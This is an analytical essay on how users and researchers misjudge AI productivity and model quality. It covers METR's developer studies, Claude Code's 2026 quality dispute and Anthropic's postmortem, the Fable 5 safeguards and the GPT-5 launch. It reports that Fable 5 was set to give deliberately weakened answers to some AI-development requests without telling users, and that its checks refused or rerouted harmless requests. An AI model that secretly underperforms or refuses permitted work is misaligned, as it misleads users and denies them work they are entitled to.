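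The researchers had told half of the participants that the AI had worsened people's performance and raised their stress. Even these participants expected to do better with it. Some may not have taken in the warning. In an online follow-up with 90 people, those who had to answer questions about the warning correctly before continuing were less optimistic than the rest. They did not expect to get more answers right with the AI, but still thought they would do slightly better overall.

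The studies' results are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether belief changes performance. Kloft and colleagues measured a gain in accuracy of 0.7 percentage points. The second word-puzzle experiment was designed to detect differences of about 2.8 points or more, so it would probably have missed an effect of this size. Belief may also not have caused the gain. Of the 64 participants, 10 said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI and 27 said they had been partly suspicious, but the gain did not depend on these answers. Participants gave them after learning of the deception, so some may have exaggerated their doubts. Alternatively, the word "active" on the screen may have led people to try a little harder.

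If belief does improve performance, the improvement is much smaller than people think. Participants in the letter experiment credited the AI with about 13 extra correct answers out of 200 (the average of their estimates from before and after the task). The measured difference was between one and two.

### Developers who felt faster

The AI in these experiments did nothing, so participants had little to notice. They might judge more accurately when using a real tool for work they know well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used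 the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed for tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%. The measured times were 19% longer with AI.

With only 16 people, the size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The misjudgement is better established, because even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. METR (2025) also considered the finding that people are bad at estimating their speed-up from AI much more reliable than the claim that AI slows developers down. METR still surveys people about how much AI helps them, but warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026).

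If experienced programmers in the trial could use a tool for months and misjudge whether it saved them time, a programmer's impression that a new version is 20% faster than the last is weak evidence that it is. However, nobody in the trial compared two versions of a model.

The slowdown has probably ended. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) thought it likely, after talking to programmers, that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they had difficulty measuring the change. They had begun a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one, but both margins of error included no effect.

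Many programmers no longer wanted to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them. Among those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

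Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts each of the other four to 2 hours, saving 32 of the 100 hours. If the programmer leaves those four tasks out of the experiment, it will measure no saving.

Becker and colleagues concluded that their estimates were probably too low. This is likely but not certain, because the programmers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, and the first trial had shown that such expectations could be unreliable. The estimates would still be too low if the programmers exaggerated the benefit on every task, as long as they knew roughly which tasks AI helped with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and arrived at a speed-up of 20%, using assumptions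 deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. Programmers who multitasked while an AI agent worked also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and adjusting for missing tasks doesn't correct that.

Giving everybody an AI and varying the version avoids most of these difficulties. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, so they didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back a task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This figure comes from a single task where a clock can measure success, so the difference between the models could be much larger or smaller in work where people have to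 judge the quality of the result.

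## Claude's quality complaints in 2025 and 2026

Rising standards can produce complaints about a model that has not changed. But many users who complained about Anthropic's Claude in late summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, were right that something was wrong, and the company eventually confirmed it. Some also believed that Anthropic had secretly weakened, or "nerfed", the model to save computing power. Nobody has shown that to be true, although Anthropic did make one of the changes behind the complaints knowing it would reduce quality somewhat.

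### Three bugs in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers were inconsistent or worse than before. Anthropic found three faults in the software that serves its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

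The faults affected different models at different times. A notice on Anthropic's status page, quoted by Willison (2025), listed one problem from August 5 to September 4, whose effect grew from August 29, and another from August 26 to September 5. The routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

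Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the later dispute, the company attributed this to Claude's ability to recover well from individual mistakes. A test that checks only whether the model finished a task can show a steady score while users run into more small failures along the way.

Averaging also hides a fault that affects few requests. If a bug cuts the success rate from 80% to 60% on 16% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points, which is hard to see in a test with a few hundred questions. Yet people whose requests are affected see twice as many failures as before.

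Anthropic also denied suspicions that it had made Claude worse to save computing power. "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load", it wrote in a postmortem (an account of what went wrong) that Willison quoted. It said that bugs alone had caused the problems.

### What the session logs measured

The next dispute, over Claude Code, began with a small fault in the harness. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team confirmed that Anthropic introduced the fault on January 26, 2026, and removed it two days later. Complaints then grew through March. VentureBeat (2026) reported that on April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub, writing that Claude Code had become too unreliable for complex engineering.

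Her complaint stood out because it included data. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the analysis to Ben Vanik, who posted a version of it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). News stories usually described the logs as Laurenzo's, but Vanik called the data his own. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write the report, which ends with a plea in the model's voice to "give me back my ability to think". The plea isn't evidence of anything, but the report's counts are worth taking seriously.

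Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. Vanik's records from January 30 to April 1 contained 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude reads a file, edits it or runs a program. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to February 12, and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

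These figures show that Vanik's sessions changed a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that Claude itself changed, because his work changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The percentages for unread files also imply only about 1,160 edits in the early period, compared with about 14,900 in the later one.

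The report's figure of an 80-fold rise in requests to the model from February to March cannot be right. Vanik counted 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests, and every prompt takes at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count.

The report attributed the fall to a change Anthropic began phasing in on March 5, which hid the text of Claude's reasoning from users. But this explanation doesn't fit benvanik's own weekly figures, in which most of the fall came before that date.

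| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes to Claude Code that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; hiding of reasoning begins |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Caching bug begins |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

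### Where the 67% came from

On April 7, the developer Om Patel posted on X that someone had "actually measured" how much "dumber" Claude had become, and that the answer was 67%. VentureBeat reported that the post spread widely.

The 67% figure came from Vanik's analysis and measured a drop in the length of Claude's reasoning, not in its intelligence. Claude writes out this reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before it answers or acts. Vanik estimated that its median length fell from about 2,200 characters between January 30 and February 8 to about 720 in late February. The shorter reasoning may well have made Claude worse at hard tasks, but the logs don't show that Claude solved 67% fewer problems.

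Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, objected that the analysis had probably mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He wrote on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that the March change affected only the display and that Claude still reasoned as before. His objection is fair for the later logs, but it doesn't refute the 67% figure, because all the reasoning text was still visible in February. The display change also couldn't affect the counts of files read and edited.

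Even for March, Vanik estimated the length of the hidden text rather than counting it as zero. He used the signature attached to each piece of reasoning, a string of characters that stays in the log when the text is hidden. In 7,146 cases where he had both, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971 (1 would be a perfect match). The estimate works only if hiding the text did not change the signatures. The visible text may also be an unreliable measure. Shihipar said that changes to the summaries of Claude's thinking had affected how some users measured it, so if the logs held summaries, shorter text could mean shorter summaries rather than less thinking.

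Cherny accepted that two other changes could have reduced the reasoning. He dated one, a lower default effort, to March 3, which is too late to explain a fall in February. The other was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each step instead of giving it a fixed budget. It became the default for Opus 4.6 on February 9, the day after Vanik's baseline period ended. So the 67% figure comes from comparing reasoning under two different systems, and perhaps from two different models.

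Adaptive thinking may have made Claude's output worse. Cherny later read five transcripts from another user who had been using Claude at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the steps where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The steps with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some steps too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off while the company investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and still got poor results.

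### BridgeBench's two tests

BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up, produced the other number that seemed to prove the case. On April 12, its operator, BridgeMind, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy and second place to 68.3% and tenth place, and called this proof that the model was "nerfed". Okoth reported that BridgeMind also claimed a 98% rise in hallucinations (*Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, 2026). The two accuracy scores imply that errors rose from 16.7% to 31.7%, an increase of about 90%.

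Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, VentureBeat reported, he found that Claude's score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%. He put most of that difference down to a single invented answer on a task that BridgeMind had run only once. (He seems to have scored the answers somewhat differently, since the published score for the six-task run was 83.3%.)

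If Calcraft's 85.4% is on roughly the same scale as the published 68.3%, Claude averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks. The reported 15-point drop therefore came almost entirely from adding tasks that were harder for Claude. A drop of about two points on six tasks is not evidence of a decline, but the test was also too small to rule one out.

### Early denials

Cherny replied "This is false" on X to accusations that Anthropic had secretly and deliberately weakened Claude Code. He said the company had lowered the default effort because users complained that Claude consumed too many tokens, and had announced the change in the changelog and in a message shown when people opened the program. On April 11, Shihipar denied that Anthropic degraded its models to cope with demand, and said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality.

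*The Claude Code Nerf* denies that Anthropic announced the changes in any release notes. This is probably unfair regarding the effort setting, since the company later repeated that it had explained that change in the program itself. But an announcement doesn't help people who miss it. One programmer replied to Cherny that they had learned of the new default only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day fixing the resulting problems.

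Anthropic had also given users reason to be suspicious. On March 26, it announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster during busy weekday hours, "to manage growing demand". About 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. The change limited usage and did not weaken the model, but it showed that the company was short of computing power.

Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and others complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response. Cherny had meanwhile closed Laurenzo's GitHub complaint as completed.

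### The three causes in the April 23 postmortem

On April 23, Anthropic confirmed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Claude Code had got worse. The company attributed the complaints to three changes, which also affected its Cowork product and a toolkit for building agents.

Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with reasoning effort set to high by default. For some users, the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on March 4 (Cherny had said March 3). In its internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and the company reversed the change to the default on April 7.

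On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to save computation. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its previous edits are available at each step. The servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, so that the next request takes less computation. After a long pause, the cache is gone and the servers have to process everything again. To reduce that work, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

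Instead, the program kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent piece. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task could disappear. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it forgot things, repeated itself and made strange choices. The deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. The bug happened to arrive on the day that the company announced tighter limits for busy hours, so users had two reasons to notice their allowances shrinking. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

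On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep it brief. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during its investigation, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. It did not name the evaluation or give the results of the others. The instruction took effect more than a month after the complaints began and lasted only four days, so it can explain little of the spring's discontent.

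| Change | In force | Who was affected | Likely complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Less careful work |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who resumed a session after an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, allowances running out |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

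A programmer who worked in short sessions at the default effort would have found Claude Code less thorough from March 4, better after April 7 and perhaps worse again on April 16. A colleague who used high effort but left sessions open over lunch would have noticed nothing until March 26, then found it forgetful for two weeks. Someone whose own software called the model through the API should have seen no change, because Anthropic says the API was unaffected. On a forum, the first two would seem to describe a single long decline with inconsistent symptoms, and the third would seem to deny an obvious problem.

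According to VentureBeat's description of the April 7 changelog entry, Anthropic restored high effort for business customers and people who paid by API key. The entry did not mention individual subscribers, some of whom may have waited longer. The BridgeBench announcement came two days after Anthropic fixed the caching bug and four days before it added the instruction to be brief. Unless BridgeMind ran its second test at medium effort or some days earlier, none of the three changes could have affected the result.

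### Why the tests did not show it

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Its staff also often used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had, so their own use only partly tested the customers' version.

The caching bug was especially hard to find, and identifying its cause took more than a week. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An internal experiment with message queuing and a change in how the program displayed thinking made it harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public build. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus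 4.6 did not.

Before Anthropic lowered the effort setting, its tests had shown a small loss of quality. The company judged the loss acceptable but underestimated how much users would mind.

Outside tests did no better. Marginlab, which runs a daily benchmark of Claude Code, still listed the tool's status as "Nominal" around the time of Laurenzo's complaint, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. But the tracker was too small to show whether users were imagining the problems. A co-author of the programming test SWE-bench said in a January discussion, in which Thariq also took part, that the tracker seemed to run just 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

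If a model passes 60% of tasks, its score on a random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. The margin is smaller when the same tasks are used each time, but a three-point drop would still be easy to miss. A benchmark that starts each task in a new session also cannot trigger a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour, however many tasks it includes.

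### Whether Anthropic "nerfed" Claude

Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. No public evidence contradicts this if "model" means the weights. Willison (2026) accepted that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the harness was at fault, not the models. Two of the three changes also look like ordinary mistakes. One bug made Anthropic's servers process the same conversations repeatedly, which a company trying to save computing power would be unlikely to do on purpose.

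Critics have a better case about the effort setting, which Anthropic deliberately lowered knowing that this made answers slightly worse. People who paid for Claude Code were buying the whole product, not just the model's weights, so they could reasonably say the company had downgraded it. The accusation that Anthropic did this in secret is weaker, because a notice in the program told users about the change and they could undo it.

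Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. It gave speed as the main reason for medium effort, but added that the setting helped users get more out of their usage limits. Those limits exist because computing power is scarce and expensive, so the change may have served the company as well as its users. *The Claude Code Nerf* argues that a fixed subscription makes quiet downgrades almost inevitable. Its main example is Vanik's estimate that his March usage would have cost $42,121 at pay-per-request prices, while his subscription cost $400. This shows that Anthropic had a motive to reduce Claude's reasoning for its heaviest users, but not that it did so for that reason.

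Some users suspected that Anthropic reduced Claude's reasoning at busy times. benvanik's report found the opposite of what these users expected, with estimated reasoning after March 8 about 18% shorter in the evening and at night than during working hours on the US west coast. The report still concluded that Anthropic was rationing by load, because the ratio of the highest hourly figure to the lowest had risen from 2.6 to 8.8. But the two highest figures come from hours with only 13 and 50 samples, and without those hours the ratio is still 2.6.

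The postmortem is also the company's own account, and outsiders can check only parts of it. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so a programmer can inspect what it sends, including the effort setting and the instruction to delete old reasoning. Outsiders cannot see how the servers handle a request, which is where any secret throttling would take place. The postmortem's timing did not help the company's credibility either. Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that it was constructive but came about seven weeks after the first change.

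The postmortem also leaves the best-known evidence largely unexplained. Vanik's figures had fallen sharply by late February, before any of the three changes. Laurenzo's team had been using maximum effort for some time, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, so the lower default should not have affected it. The caching bug began only a week before the logs end. Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, and Cherny had said Anthropic was investigating it, but the postmortem does not mention it. A switch to a new model, a change in Vanik's projects or a combination of these could also have caused the fall. The postmortem therefore confirms that users in general had grounds to complain, but it does not validate the analysis that made the complaints famous.

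### Claude Fable 5 and the substitute model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that openly gave some users a weaker model than the one they had selected. Automatic checks screened each request, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered many of those about hacking or biology. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that the checks would catch some harmless requests.

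In Anthropic's apps, a notice announces the switch, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger them. After a switch, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. Someone who overlooks the notice could use Opus for an afternoon and conclude that Fable is disappointing. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Through the API, a flagged request is refused by default.

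*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second with Opus's help, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods differed by only 0.22 points. Both GPQA scores are accurate, but the higher one partly measures Opus, and the lower one measures the safeguards more than Fable's knowledge of science. The 94th place ranking might be the more useful warning for a chemist, but it would greatly understate how good the model is for most programmers.

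A less visible safeguard caused more anger. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way.

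Less than seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it never intentionally degraded its models. That assurance now needed a qualification, although the policy was meant to prevent misuse, not to save money, and the company had disclosed it, though deep in a long document. The policy also made suspicion harder to dispel, because an AI developer who got a poor result could not tell whether the model had failed or the policy had limited it.

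Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said it had used hidden safeguards to release the model quickly with few false alarms, because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses, so those take longer to build. Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 still pass certain requests about AI development to an Opus model, but users are now told when this happens. In July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a similar fallback, Fortune reported that some users still found Fable 5's safeguards too strict for coding, security work and biology.

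## The GPT-5 launch of August 2025 and the belief that progress had stalled

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that sent some questions to a strong model and others to a much weaker one. Some users therefore got answers from a weaker model than they expected, as users of Claude Fable 5 later did. OpenAI had promised a major advance, but within a week well-known magazines were suggesting that AI progress had stalled. OpenAI overstated the improvement and the magazines understated it, largely because people were comparing GPT-5 with different earlier models.

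### What OpenAI promised

Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman posted a picture of the Death Star from a Star Wars film, and the post got almost six million views. In *GPT-5*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, quoted Altman as saying at the presentation that GPT-3 had been like a high school student and GPT-4o perhaps like a college student, but GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Releases GPT-5, Says It's Shutting Down All Previous Models* that Altman likened the change to the iPhone's switch to high-density screens at a press briefing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) announced "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

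When Altman compared the models to students, he went straight from GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, to GPT-5. He skipped o1 and o3, which OpenAI had released in between and trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. The launch post claimed a leap over every earlier model, including o3, which was less than four months old. A large improvement on o3 was much harder to achieve than one on GPT-4o.

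OpenAI had also described GPT-5 in more modest terms. In February, Altman had said it would be a system combining much of the company's technology, including o3, so that users no longer had to choose from a confusing list of models. Timothy B. Lee, who quoted this in his newsletter Understanding AI, thought disappointment was inevitable and that OpenAI had done nothing in particular to hype the release. He argued that people expected a lot because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been so consequential. Lee is probably right about where the expectations began, but calling GPT-5 a "PhD level expert in anything" probably raised them.

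### The router's first day

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. The router failed on the first day. Altman wrote the next day that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in full in Willison, 2025). He promised to change how the router made its decisions, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on thinking manually.

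The router could also choose badly when it was working. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by the commentator Zvi, includes early reactions from Ethan Mollick, a professor who had tried GPT-5 before its release. Mollick found the router somewhat arbitrary in which problems it treated as hard, and said that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst.

Because of this, a better set of models could give some people worse answers. Suppose that o3 solves 75% of a user's hard problems, GPT-5's reasoning model solves 80% and its fast model solves 50%. (These rates are invented.) If the router sends two thirds of the problems to the fast model, the user's success rate is

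2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 80% = 60%

A user who had always picked o3 would see a drop of 15 points, while one who manually picked the new reasoning model would see a rise of 5.

Later figures suggest that the gap between a fast model and a reasoning model can be large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158.7 on it, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6. That 15-point gap is about what the best models gain in a year.

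The broken router can explain only some of the disappointment. It had no effect on tests that developers ran through the API, where they chose the model themselves. OpenAI had also imposed tight temporary usage limits, shown faulty charts in its presentation and removed GPT-4o without warning. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman later said the company had "totally screwed up" the launch.

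### What the first verdicts rested on

Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He pointed to mistakes that users had posted within hours, to its trouble following the rules of chess and to pictures that got the parts of objects wrong, although some people replied that an older model was still making the pictures. He had tried GPT-5 for about an hour and conceded that it was "not a terrible model". The mistakes are good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 was an expert on any subject, but they are poor evidence about how much OpenAI's models had improved, because that depends on how often the older ones made such mistakes.

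Marcus argued that GPT-5 was only an incremental advance. He wrote that people had widely seen GPT-4 as a radical advance over GPT-3, but that GPT-5 was "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", xAI's Grok 4. However, OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4 almost three years apart, while Grok 4 came from a rival company a month before GPT-5. Even if AI had been improving faster than ever, models would have improved much less in one month than in three years.

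William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that every step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump and that "four to five was not noticeably better". Taken literally, the second claim is wrong, because GPT-5 was much better than the GPT-4 of March 2023. But ChatGPT's users had not been using that model the week before GPT-5 launched, and few of them could have remembered precisely what it got wrong.

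On the prediction market Polymarket, OpenAI's odds of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. This did not show that progress had stalled, because the odds were for OpenAI's position relative to its rivals. They would have fallen just as far if every company had been advancing quickly and OpenAI had lost its lead.

On August 12, 2025, The New Yorker published *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Its subheading called GPT-5 the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models "has stalled". According to the summary on Newport's website, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved because companies pretrained bigger models on more text. This brought diminishing returns after GPT-4, he argued, so companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport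 expected post-training to produce better products but no more great leaps.

Other publications drew similar conclusions. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a detailed reply to them, a Financial Times article on whether AI was hitting a wall quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas about AI. The newspaper left out his next remark, that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly", and changed the article after he complained.

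### The choice of baseline

Epoch AI's index shows how much the size of the GPT-5 step depends on the starting point.

| Earlier model | Released | Index | GPT-5's lead (GPT-5 = 150.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 3.1 |

GPT-5's lead over o3 was about an eighth of its lead over GPT-4, so subscribers who had been using o3 for hard questions had good reason to find the new model only slightly better. Zvi thought the reasoning version of GPT-5 was a substantial upgrade over o3, but Daniel Litt, who tested it on mathematics, saw at most a very slight improvement. People who had only used GPT-4o could gain far more, if the router gave them the reasoning model.

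Which baseline is right depends on the question. OpenAI claimed a leap over all its previous models, so it is fair to judge that claim against o3, and 2.9 points is a small leap. Whether progress had stalled is a question about speed, so the answer depends on both the size of the gain and the time between the models.

Time horizons make this easier to calculate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR proposed the measure after timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running AI models on the same tasks and working out how each model's chance of success fell as the tasks got longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The model may take much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The tasks come mostly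 from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't apply to all work.

GPT-5 also cannot do everything a person can do in two hours. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Epoch AI's comparison of the two jumps

Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements both times. Most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had scored well enough to be informative were too easy by 2025, so Epoch AI could not simply use the same ones for both steps. To capture "perceived progress", it chose benchmarks that AI researchers had cited widely in each period, especially ones that the earlier model had struggled with. For GPT-5, these included graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

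This is a reasonable way to find out whether GPT-5 could do things that people had seen GPT-4 fail at. It can't show which of the two jumps was larger, because they were measured on different benchmarks. The method also favours large gains, since a benchmark on which the old model did badly leaves plenty of room to improve, and researchers tend to lose interest in benchmarks when nobody makes progress on them. Epoch AI itself called such comparisons difficult and subjective. On three of the tests, it had no results for the original GPT-4 and used a later version, which probably made GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

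The opposite bias affects benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum. New Scientist reported that GPT-5's gains on many benchmarks were smaller than GPT-4's had been. When Obsolete asked for examples, the reporter, Alex Wilkins, mentioned HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-4 gained 67 points and GPT-5 only 26, but GPT-5 had only 33 left to gain. Measured by failure rate, GPT-5 was the bigger improvement, since it failed a fifth as often as GPT-4, while GPT-4 failed a third as often as GPT-3.

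A time horizon has no upper limit of this kind, so it allows a fairer comparison. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Obsolete puts the horizons at nine seconds for GPT-3 and five minutes for GPT-4, and says the smaller second jump suggests a relative slowdown. However, the second jump also took less time. A comment in *tdko's shortform* gives o3's horizon as 92 minutes, so the step from o3 to GPT-5 can be compared too.

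| Step | Growth in time horizon | Time between releases | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 34 months | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 29 months | 6.2 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1.5-fold | 3.7 months | 6.5 months |

By this measure, progress came at almost the same rate in the step that amazed people and the step that bored them. The data are too imprecise to support so close a match. METR estimated 162 minutes for the next model in the series, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but could not rule out anything between 75 and 350 minutes. The figure for the short step from o3 is therefore rough, and GPT-3's nine seconds come from a model that could barely attempt such tasks. But a stall should have produced a much longer doubling time, and these estimates don't show one.

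METR added GPT-5's result to its public list at the time of the launch, so it was available to anyone writing that week that progress had stalled.

### One release or five

Suppose a company's best model has a time horizon of 10 minutes, and that a year later the company can build one with a horizon of 100 minutes. If it releases nothing in the meantime, its customers see a tenfold gain in one day. If it spreads the same gain evenly over five releases, each has a horizon 10^(1/5), or about 1.58, times as long as the last:

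10 → 16 → 25 → 40 → 63 → 100 minutes

The total gain is the same, but the largest step between versions is 1.58-fold instead of tenfold. Customers who try every version may feel that little ever improves, even though someone returning after a year away would be very surprised by the change.

These numbers are close to what happened in the following years. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At that speed, five equal releases would come about ten weeks apart. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and that later leaders have kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

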